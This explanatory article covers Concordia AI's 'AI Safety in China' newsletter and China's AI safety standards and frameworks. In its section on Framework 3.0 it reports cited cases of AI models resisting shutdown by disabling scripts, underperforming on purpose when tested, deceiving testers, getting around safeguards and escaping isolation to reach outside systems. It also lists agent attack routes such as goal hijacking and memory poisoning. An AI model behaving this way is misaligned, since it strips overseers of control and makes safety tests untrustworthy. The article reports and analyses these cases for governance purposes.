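# Concordia AI's "AI Safety in China" newsletter on Chinese AI safety standards and company commitments

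## The newsletter, its publisher and the Chinese bodies it follows

*AI Safety in China* is an English-language newsletter about how Chinese officials, companies and researchers deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has published it on Substack since 2023. It covers diplomacy, domestic rules, technical research and the views of Chinese experts.

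Much of the newsletter's domestic coverage is about standards and company commitments. TC260, a national standards committee, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every year since. It also writes the technical standards that companies test their chatbots against before offering them to the Chinese public. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. These documents come from different parts of China's government and industry and carry very different legal weight.

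### Concordia AI and its newsletter

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI after some years of working with Chinese and Western institutions. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tse recalled starting in AI at Tsinghua University, being a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, and consulting for OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Tse said Concordia AI sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies, helps AI companies write safety frameworks and convenes international meetings. Its research for readers abroad, including the newsletter, is part of its international work.

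Concordia AI launched the newsletter with *AI Safety in China #1* in the late summer of 2023, planning an issue roughly every two weeks. Other projects delayed several issues, and by April 2025 Concordia AI was aiming for one a month, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). *AI Safety in China #26* came out in April 2026, an average of one issue every five or six weeks since the start. An unnumbered update followed, and by September 2026 the regular issues had become "Briefs", which continue the old numbering. Briefs #28 to #31 appeared between 10 September and 29 October, fairly close to the original fortnightly plan.

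The bylines and headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* have also changed. Early issues carry only the organisation's name, while the Briefs carry the names of Gabriel Wagner and, usually, Erik Lindblad. The old headlines listed topics, but the headline of Brief #31 is about what China's new AI export controls "really mean", and adds that they are not the end of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download).

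Most entries have followed the same structure since the first issue. "Background" gives the date and the issuing body, a middle part (labelled "Content" in later issues) summarises the document, and "Implications" gives Concordia AI's opinion. A typical entry, in issue #26, covers AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, a set of safety tests that a government think tank released in February 2026. The entry lists the new test categories, including deception and loss of control. Under "Implications", Concordia AI called the expansion noteworthy, pointed out that the test results published during 2025 had covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and questioned how soon results for the new categories would follow.

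The newsletter does not fully separate opinion from summary. The short "Key Takeaways" at the top of each issue also contain judgments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the autumn 2024 issue with the first coverage of the Governance Framework, dropped the usual headings to save space, so opinion and summary appear in the same paragraph.

### Two families of institutions

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* calls the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) "the country's lead AI regulator". CAC oversees online content, data security and privacy, and it led the work on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but works closely with CAC. It wrote the technical document that CAC's chatbot registration process relies on,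 and it drafted the Governance Framework under CAC's guidance. The framework's first version and version 3.0 both came out at the annual cybersecurity week, version 3.0 in Jinan in September 2026, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. TC260's ties to CAC are close enough that China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a critical essay by Alex Colville, treats the generative AI standards as CAC's own.

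The other family belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank behind the benchmark in issue #26, is part of MIIT. CAICT writes reports on AI governance and tests models, and some of its former leaders have moved to government posts. Companies can register for its tests, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, and CAICT has usually published the results without company names. It works closely with the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which launched the December 2024 commitments. AIIA is an industry body, but four central government departments oversee it.

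MIIT also set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. The committee writes industry standards, which rank below the national standards that TC260 drafts.

The regulators and the bodies close to industry overlap in roles and personnel. MIIT also makes binding rules. In April 2026, it and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. CAC oversees the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry association with an AI safety committee. A CAICT official is now a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group.

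### From law to pledge

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has described Chinese AI policy as a series of layers. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a conference talk, began with binding regulations and ended with softer measures such as voluntary standards. With guidance documents and company pledges added, the ladder looks like this:

| Rung | Case | Who is behind it | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
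| Binding regulation | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | CAC and other agencies | The company cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public |
| Recommended national standard | TC260's generative AI standards | TC260 | None on paper, but registration may fail |
| Guidance document | AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | None directly |
| Voluntary pledge | AI Safety Commitments | AIIA and the companies | No penalty, though CAICT asks for progress reports |

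Regulators enforce the second rung through registration. *2024 in Review* (Concordia AI, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer of a public chatbot or image generator tests it with a bank of questions covering the risks in a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The cyberspace authorities get access to the model before launch and check its performance themselves. Then both the provincial and the national authority have to approve it. Concordia AI compared this to a licensing regime and counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year.

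Outside analysts disagree about how much the standards constrain companies. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), a survey from a research centre at Georgetown University, found it unclear how far companies would follow them in the rush to release new models. China Media Project says no model can launch legally in China without passing them. The registration procedure supports China Media Project's view for public chatbots. But the 2023 measures seem to exclude research that is not open to the public, and possibly AI that a company uses only internally, as Concordia AI noted at the time, so TC260 standards are closer to advice in those cases.

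The Governance Framework did not go through such a procedure, and Concordia AI described it as "not a formal standard". It has influence through the standards TC260 writes afterwards. In January 2025 the committee published a draft map of 24 current and future standards meant to put the Framework into practice. The commitments have no registration office, and no drafting committee to turn them into rules. They are backed only by the companies' signatures and CAICT's requests for information.

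### One word for safety and security

The Chinese titles of TC260's generative AI standards, the Governance Framework and the company commitments all contain the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", terms that English-speaking specialists distinguish. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI defined AI safety as protection against broad harm from AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. Its rule is to write "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear. The translation newsletter ChinAI also uses "safety/security" in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

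Elsewhere, English translations tend to use either "safety" or "security". The Framework and the company commitments are about "safety" in English. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* used "security" when it covered the final versions of TC260's generative AI standards, which deal mostly with content, but CSET used "safety" in the title of its survey of the same standards. A reader who knows only the English could take a safety commitment for a promise to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a security standard for a set of defences against hackers, but the Chinese word doesn't justify either assumption.

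*Anquan* can also carry a political meaning. China Media Project argues that official Chinese usage puts the security of the regime first, and notes that the list of risks in the generative AI standard opens with violations of "core socialist values". Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. The test is small, but its results are consistent with the standard's priorities on political subjects. They do not show whether the same companies also test for weapons misuse, which *anquan* can cover too.

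There are signs that the Chinese meaning is moving towards the international one. The Communist Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting that sets national policy, called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*, and the official English text has "safety" where some earlier translations had "security". Concordia AI pointed out the change. A translator's choice is weak evidence on its own. Lists of specific risks are better evidence, and in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a new Chinese standards roadmap.

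Slogans are the hardest to interpret. Chinese officials and experts often call for technology that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". In issue #19, Concordia AI described the phrase as a typical Chinese position when discussing a security-linked think tank's essay that did not explicitly address loss of control. In the next issue, *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI wrote that the same slogan in another author's essay "suggests concern about loss of control". The earlier reading is safer because "controllable" may mean that humans can stop a machine or that the state can supervise a technology.

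### Frontier risks as the yardstick

Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or humans losing control of the system. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI followed the 2023 British AI Safety Summit in defining frontier AI to include both the most capable general-purpose models and narrower models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It left out autonomous weapons. It also left out the theft of model weights, which it classed as a security matter.

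The newsletter's first issue announced a focus on "extreme risks from frontier AI models", and Concordia AI has judged Chinese documents by how far they address those risks ever since. It noted that the 2023 measures on generative AI did not address them, but said the measures' registration and assessment tools could later be used to do so. It singled out the Governance Framework for its "substantial treatment" of frontier risks. When the final versions of the first national standards on generative AI came out, it complained that they were limited to current harms.

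Together, these assessments show that the non-binding Framework gives more space to frontier risks than do the regulation and standards that determine whether a chatbot may launch, although no single issue spells this out.

Judging Chinese documents by how they treat frontier risks can distort a reader's sense of what they mostly cover. TC260's technical document of February 2024 names deception, self-replication and weapons misuse as long-term risks, but it contains no concrete tests for them, and most of its text concerns training data and content. Concordia AI reported this accurately, but someone who reads mainly for frontier risks will still remember the brief mention better than the rest of the document. The newsletter also describes political content briefly and neutrally. Its 2024 review mentions "core socialist values" once in passing and elsewhere refers to "domestic Chinese concerns".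 China Media Project devotes most of its essay to those concerns.

The newsletter's coverage has broadened over time. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the unnumbered update from spring 2026, opens with rules on companion chatbots, and Brief #31 has an item on employment.

### Reporter and participant

Concordia AI describes itself as independent, with no government or political affiliation or funding. It also takes part in the field it reports on. Its 2024 report lists a role as deputy chief expert on AIIA's safety governance committee, and that year a staff member, Fang Liang, took part in the committee's seminar on AI risk management. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, wrote a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs TC260's AI safety working group, which Concordia AI joined in spring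 2026.

Concordia AI disclosed consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and stated that none of this business was connected with the report.

This position helps foreign readers a good deal because Concordia AI's staff read the Chinese texts, know the committees and can tell a working draft from a serious plan. Their knowledge matters more as the public record gets worse. CSET found that the full texts of new standards often become public only months after adoption. As a member of the working group, Concordia AI should also learn of TC260's plans earlier, though nothing obliges it to publish what it learns.

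Readers have more reason to allow for bias in the newsletter's tone and emphasis than in its facts. Concordia AI has reason to be polite about the work of a committee it sits on, and to notice common ground because its mission includes international cooperation. Yet it has plainly criticised bodies and companies close to it. It remarked on the narrow range of CAICT's published results, said DeepSeek's account of its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures, and called a claim by Ant Group about its ethics staffing difficult to verify.

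The spring 2026 update includes an entry on a 90-page TC260 report about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In the entry, Concordia AI calls TC260 one of China's most important standards bodies and mentions its new safety working group. Concordia AI had just joined that group, but it disclosed this only in the list of its own activities at the end of the update.

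## The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 and its two revisions

TC260 released the first version of the Framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024 with an official English translation. The short document is built around a list of risks, followed by chapters of countermeasures and a table that matches every risk with the measures meant to address it. A reader can look up a severe risk, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, and see what TC260 wanted developers to do about it.

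### What version 1.0 contains

The Framework has four principles. Under "inclusive and prudent" governance, regulators leave room for innovation and step in when AI threatens national security, the public interest or people's rights. "Agile governance" means adjusting the measures as the technology changes. The other two principles are combining technical measures with good management, and cooperating internationally. The opening statement also includes a call to "prioritize the innovative development of AI".

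TC260 then lists 26 risks, half of them "inherent" to the technology. Six of these concern models and algorithms: results that nobody can explain, bias, poor robustness, theft or tampering, invented answers, and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model). Four concern data, including unlawful collection and "poisoning", where an attacker plants errors in the training data. The last three concern AI systems, which here include software tools, computing infrastructure and the supply chain. In the supply-chain entry, TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut off chips and software.

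The other 13 risks come from how people use AI, and TC260 sorted them into four groups:

- **Cyberspace risks** include harmful content, staff pasting confidential information into chatbots, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- **Real-world risks** are failures in fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis, ordinary crime, and misuse of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications.
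- **Cognitive risks** are information cocoons, in which people see only what suits their preferences, and "cognitive warfare", such as using fake news to interfere in another country.
- **Ethical risks** are discrimination, disruption of the traditional social order, and AI becoming uncontrollable in the future.

Only three of the 26 entries (cyberattacks, dual-use misuse and uncontrollable AI) clearly match the newsletter's idea of frontier risks. Most of the document is about more ordinary problems.

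TC260 set out 21 technical measures, ten broader governance measures and 35 guidelines to address these risks. The guidelines are for developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government, and the general public. Developers should test their models regularly, write detailed reports on the results, and be able to roll back a commercial product to an earlier version. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities and keep a contractual right to cut off customers who misuse a system. The advice to the public is mostly common sense, such as choosing reputable providers and not typing in sensitive information unnecessarily.

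### Following the frontier risks to the countermeasures

TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The closing table matches this risk with two technical measures. One is to limit services to what a user needs and remove features that people might abuse. The other is to get better at tracing the end use of AI systems, to prevent applications such as weapons manufacturing. The chapter on data adds a third precaution, keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data, but the table lists it only under data risks.

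These measures are sensible but incomplete. TC260 did not ask developers to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. It also set no level of dangerous capability at which developers must add stronger safeguards or withhold the model. Limiting services and tracing end use work only when the provider runs the model. Once a company has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and of the three precautions only filtering the training data still has much effect.

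The table offers even less on loss of control. TC260 imagined AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The only technical measure listed for these risks is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help a power company shut down a misbehaving system, but they would not help a developer find out before release whether a new model tends to resist being shut down.

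The measure listed for cyberattacks does not address the risk described. TC260 warned that AI can find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code, but the measure in the table is a mechanism to stop outsiders from tampering with the model while it runs. This protects the model but not the attacker's victims. AI-designed cyber weapons also appear in the dual-use entry, where the limits on services and the tracing of end use are at least relevant.

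### The newsletter's reading and four Chinese commentaries

Concordia AI noticed the same problem in issue #17, reporting that the Framework lists uncontrollable AI and misuse in biology and cyberattacks among the risks, but that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". It credited TC260 for calling for explainability research, information sharing about safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards.

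The text supports this reading on loss of control and cyberattacks. The reading is slightly harsh on weapons, because two of the 21 technical measures mention nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by name, though the word "largely" allows for these exceptions.

Concordia AI's single paragraph also omitted some relevant provisions outside the technical chapter. The most interesting is a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", and to require safety protection from design to maintenance. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, but this was the closest version 1.0 came to special treatment for the most capable models. The guidelines also recommend that developers use "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" (methods for making a model's behaviour fit human values) and that users in key sectors keep AI under human control.

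In issue #19, Concordia AI reported on how Chinese specialists had interpreted the Framework in four commentaries in the journal *China Information Security*. The specialists worked at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a government cybersecurity body that oversees the journal; the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state-backed research group; Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory; and Zhejiang University.

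The CNITSEC researcher highlighted the provisions on preventing loss of human control, aligning AI with human values and responding to emergencies. Most of these provisions are in the guidelines and governance measures, while the newsletter was criticising the technical measures, so the researcher and the newsletter disagree less than they seem to.

The experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory focused most on catastrophic risks. They called these risks "unknown unknowns" and worried about AI combined with cyber and biological technology. They also quoted warnings from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Zhejiang University professors wanted more attention to AI agents and embodied AI, such as robots. Both topics later got their own sections in version 3.0.

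Concordia AI took the quotations as a sign that international exchanges shape Chinese thinking even among people who do not attend them. This is plausible, but only one of the four commentaries cites those sources, according to Concordia AI's summary.

Concordia AI's other inference, that the Framework would be implemented largely through standards, has held up better. It was based on CESI's emphasis on standards, which could be expected from a standards institute. But by the time issue #19 appeared, TC260 had already published its draft map of standards for carrying out the Framework.

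### Version 2.0: preventing loss of control becomes a principle

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, again during the national cybersecurity week. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards office in China, describes it as an expansion of the first version that keeps the same overall structure. The main changes were a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them by severity.

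Version 2.0 also gave more space to what TC260 calls derivative risks, the wider effects of AI on society, including employment and ethics. Sheehan and Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, regard the passage on jobs as a clear improvement. Version 1.0 referred only vaguely to changing views on employment, whereas Version 2.0 states that the value of labour as a factor of production is falling and that demand for traditional labour is declining significantly.

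The most important addition for frontier risks was a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The 2024 version listed uncontrollable AI last among the ethical risks, but TC260 now made avoiding it a premise of the whole document. China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, as calling the move from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang also wrote that the Framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

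Wang's commentary appeared on CAC's website, so its enthusiasm is no surprise. It is more informative as evidence that the regulator was willing to publish a state-backed researcher who presented human survival as an aim of Chinese AI governance.

Open-source models are a good test of whether the framework's measures had caught up with its principles. They are also a sensitive subject for China's leading developers, which publish many of their models' weights. TC260 acknowledged in version 2.0 that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but in response it asked only for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment study called the acknowledgment significant but the response "unsatisfying".

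That response deals with a different risk, which TC260 had already listed in version 1.0, that a security flaw in one model can pass unnoticed into the products other companies build on it. A criminal who retrains a model to be malicious needs only the weights, not a flaw. So a year after Concordia AI's criticism, Sheehan and Singer had found the same weakness elsewhere, that TC260 was better at naming a severe risk than at prescribing measures against it.

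One reason may be how CAC uses the Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of version 2.0, argues that Chinese AI policy had entered a calmer phase. After its rules on generative AI, CAC kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates rather than hurrying to make new binding law. If this is right, CAC can use the Framework to show its concerns without yet deciding what companies must do. Chinese regulators have since made binding rules on narrower subjects such as companion chatbots, but TC260 kept to its annual schedule, and the next version was also non-binding.

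### Version 3.0: agents, self-improvement and graded risks

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text with research institutes, companies and specialised bodies, including CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes both Chinese and English texts in one document. The preface describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also raises a concern that was absent from version 1.0. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control.

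The principles are also more explicit about extreme outcomes. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and by version 3.0 it had added threats to human survival and development. The opening statement supports work on internationally shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, and the principle on loss of control now specifically mentions uncontrolled AI agents.

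The biggest change is in how TC260 describes loss of control. Version 1.0 treated it as a distant possibility. Version 3.0 still mentions AI escaping human control among the wider risks to society, but it also lists unexpected behaviour as a weakness of today's models. To finish a task, a model may take unauthorised permissions and resources, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse instructions.

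A text box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse. One model, trying to raise its test score, exploited a flaw in its environment, broke out of isolation and got into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

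TC260 also covers cyberattacks more fully, now distinguishing between AI making attacks easier for people, defences falling behind, and agents launching attacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal. It notes that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy after release. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have difficulty checking how their safety mechanisms work.

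#### Risk grading and the framework for agents

Appendix 1 sets out how to grade risks. The main text lists the dimensions to consider, including where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Countermeasures should match the grade, so a highly capable system in a hospital network should face stricter demands than a simple writing assistant with a few hundred users. Of these three dimensions, only the level of intelligence directly concerns what the model can do, so a very capable model with few users could be dangerous before it scores highly on the other two.

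Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents. In the Chinese text it takes up nine pages, more than the entire chapter of technical countermeasures. TC260 divides the underlying risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone hijacks an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker replaces its goal.
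- **Tools:** the agent calls on a plug-in or service that an attacker has corrupted.
- **Memory:** false or stolen information in the agent's memory leads to bad decisions or leaks.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new focus in a television interview, which the news site 华侨网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that governance has to change because what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world. Wen also thought that the Framework could matter without being law, because regulators can judge companies against it. The interviewer mentioned that version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models. That goes further than version 2.0 did, though prohibitions are hard to enforce against people who run a model privately.

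#### The newsletter's Brief #29

Concordia AI led Brief #29 with version 3.0. Gabriel Wagner wrote the brief nine days after the release. The headline, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump", presents the Framework as a guide to China's position in the coming talks. The brief also covers those talks and "Pacing the Frontier", the call from AI company employees to slow automated AI development. In 2024 the newsletter gave version 1.0 one paragraph and treated it as a domestic standards story.

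The text gives some support to the diplomatic angle, since TC260 wants an early global governance framework with broad consensus and gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. But the drafters were also responding to a year of rapid progress in agents, and they had published a new version every September regardless of summits. Four days before the release, Brief #28 had already reported that China's AI regulator, CAC, was flagging loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Version 3.0 therefore continued concerns that CAC had raised separately.

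#### Has the gap closed?

The gap that Concordia AI found in 2024 has narrowed, most clearly for agents. Version 1.0's only technical measure against loss of control was emergency controls in key sectors, whereas version 3.0 has a framework for managing agents and a method for matching safeguards to risk. Managing permissions and memory does not stop a model from deceiving its testers, but it can limit the damage such a model does. Coverage is still uneven, as the safeguards against derivative risks, the category in which TC260 places AI escaping human control, fill only about a page of the Chinese text.

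Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a system of checks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of state broadcaster CNR. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. Testing would continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology develops.

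In the same CNR report, however, Wang Zhiwei of CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, another of the drafting bodies, said that regular professional testing was still urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails are especially relevant to biological misuse because they are supposed to stop a model from answering requests for help with a weapon. TC260 did not ask for a specific test of that danger in 2024, two years before Wang's remarks.

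## TC260's technical standards and the place of frontier risks in them

TC260's standards for generative AI contain numerical tests, which its Governance Framework lacks. The tests mostly cover political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. None measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon or tends to resist shutdown.

### The 31 risks and how developers test for them

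The tests go back to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document of 29 February 2024. An appendix lists 31 risks in five categories:

- **Violations of core socialist values** (8 risks), such as inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism or spreading false information.
- **Discrimination** (9 risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age.
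- **Commercial violations** (5 risks), such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets.
- **Violations of other people's rights** (7 risks), including defamation, breaches of privacy and harm to physical or mental health.
- **Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services** (2 risks), meaning inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medical information.

Developers check the training data first. They sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means the 29 risks in the first four categories. After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks. In an automated check of a tenth of the data, at least 98% must pass.

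Developers also test the model's answers, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 on every other risk. These minimums add up to 1,130, so developers can choose the topics of the remaining 870. They put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be clean.

A separate test requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable questions. The acceptable questions include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics.

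TC260 then turned the document into a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which issues national standards together with the Standardization Administration, published it on 25 April 2025 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Two companion standards came out the same day, one on data annotation and the other SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). All three took effect on 1 November 2025.

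The national standard keeps the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on bad sources in its main text but moves most of the other numbers to an appendix marked "for reference". Under its new requirements, the question bank must cover every language and medium that the service supports, and developers must regularly look for backdoors. Models that run on a user's own device need a keyword filter and safety logs. Concordia AI thought these rules might apply to some open-source models but was unsure how anyone could enforce them.

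### Why the standards bind in practice

All three national standards are formally "recommended", but companies follow them because they must register a public chatbot before launching it. In the February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to carry out its safety assessment when they file with the authorities, and to submit the report. The company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the overall assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part must all sign the report. According to Concordia AI, companies also submit their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets, which makes the standards "de facto requirements".

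According to its introduction, the national standard still supports filing and registration, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

Under the 2024 document, failing a clause worded with "should" rather than "shall" did not affect the overall result of the assessment. A company could also report that it met the requirements only partially, if it explained why and set out a plan for meeting them. The document does not specify how officials should handle such a report, so the outcome probably depends largely on them.

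### What the annotation numbers mean for one developer

The distinction between "should" and "shall" matters for the numbers that Concordia AI picked out from the annotation standard. Annotations are examples that people or software prepare for training a model. Functional annotations teach it to do tasks, while safety annotations teach it to respond safely. One sample in the standard pairs a question about downloading pirated software with a refusal and a suggestion to use legal alternatives.

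SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) recommends at least 200 safety annotations per risk and lowers the recommended share of safety annotations to 3%, from 30% in the draft, SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024). Concordia AI described these numbers as requirements, but the final version uses the Chinese word for "should" (宜) with both of its numbers, and the 30% in the draft was also a "should".

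Take a developer with 100,000 annotations who wants to follow the recommendations anyway. Under the draft, 30,000 of them should have been about safety. The new 3% share comes to only 3,000, but 200 for each of the 31 risks comes to 6,200, so the developer needs 6,200 to satisfy both. That is about a fifth of the old number. The result is very different for smaller and larger developers:

| All annotations | Draft: 30% | Final: 3% | Final: 200 per risk | Needed under the final version |
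|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 6,200 | 30,000 |

The final version is more demanding than the draft for developers with fewer than about 20,700 annotations. The 3% share requires more safety annotations than the minimum per risk only above about 207,000 annotations. The table assumes that each safety annotation counts towards one risk and that all annotations are for fine-tuning. The second assumption is needed because the draft measured the share among fine-tuning annotations, while the final version measures it among all annotations. The cut would be smaller for a developer with many annotations for purposes other than fine-tuning.

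Some of the quality rules are stricter. A reviewer must approve every safety annotation, and the developer must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety annotations fail the check. If our developer produced all 6,200 in one batch, it would have to discard them all after 311 failures. There is little pressure to meet the numbers themselves. Assessors look at the safety share and whether the annotations cover the listed risks, but the results a developer needs to pass include neither the 200 nor the 3%.

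The change in the list of drafters may help explain the cut. The draft named three organisations, all state-backed. The final version names about 40, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which would have had to pay for the extra annotations.

The change makes little difference for frontier risks, because none of the 31 risks specifically concerns weapons development or loss of control. The developer could write all 6,200 annotations without including a question about growing a dangerous pathogen.

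### The missing passage on frontier risks

In a short passage of its February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the dangers of deception, self-replication and weapons misuse. Concordia AI pointed out in issue #21 that neither the draft national standard nor the final version included this passage.

The passage's removal is probably the newsletter's most telling finding about the standards, because it came just as the document was becoming more authoritative. But the practical loss was small. The passage was in chapter 4 of the 2024 document, and the safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies never had to show that they had tested for deception or weapons misuse to register.

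It is also unclear whether the drafters objected to the passage itself. They removed the whole chapter of general provisions and moved its link with registration to the introduction. The main text of the final standard also omits the requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and software. TC260 may have wanted to keep only what an assessor could check, and a call for caution about self-replicating AI is hard to check. A few months after the May 2024 draft, TC260 listed many of the same dangers in the non-binding Governance Framework.

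Even so, the passage would have been a natural place to add real tests later. Without it, a company can work through the main document for registration and never read that its model might deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon.

### Two plans for future standards

TC260's plans included more on these risks. From 26 January to 21 February 2025, it invited comments on its draft map of standards, the AI Safety Standards System. According to SESEC (2025), the map matches standards to the risk categories in the Governance Framework. Concordia AI reported in issue #19 that the map included approved and unfinished standards on misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 also planned standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, agents and safety guardrails.

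One proposal was a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. The rest of the map is similarly uncertain, since listing a future standard commits TC260 to very little.

MIIT's new AI standards committee followed on 27 March 2025 with a draft guide covering governance capabilities, infrastructure, cybersecurity, data, models, applications and the use of AI for security. The planned standards on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), risk classification, agents and risk governance are relevant to frontier risks. The committee wanted to finish its standards in two to three years, which would mean between spring 2027 and spring 2028.

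Concordia AI called MIIT's plan "a promising signal of commitment to implementation" because it is detailed and sets short deadlines. That seems fair, though as of December 2026 it is too early to say whether MIIT will meet them.

### The emergency response guidelines

TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies on 22 September 2025. Issue #23 of AI Safety in China explains that the guidelines cover three types of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model or knocking a service offline.

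Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses, and the harm to society. The four levels range from "general" (level 4) to "especially major" (level 1). A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2, and large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be level 1.

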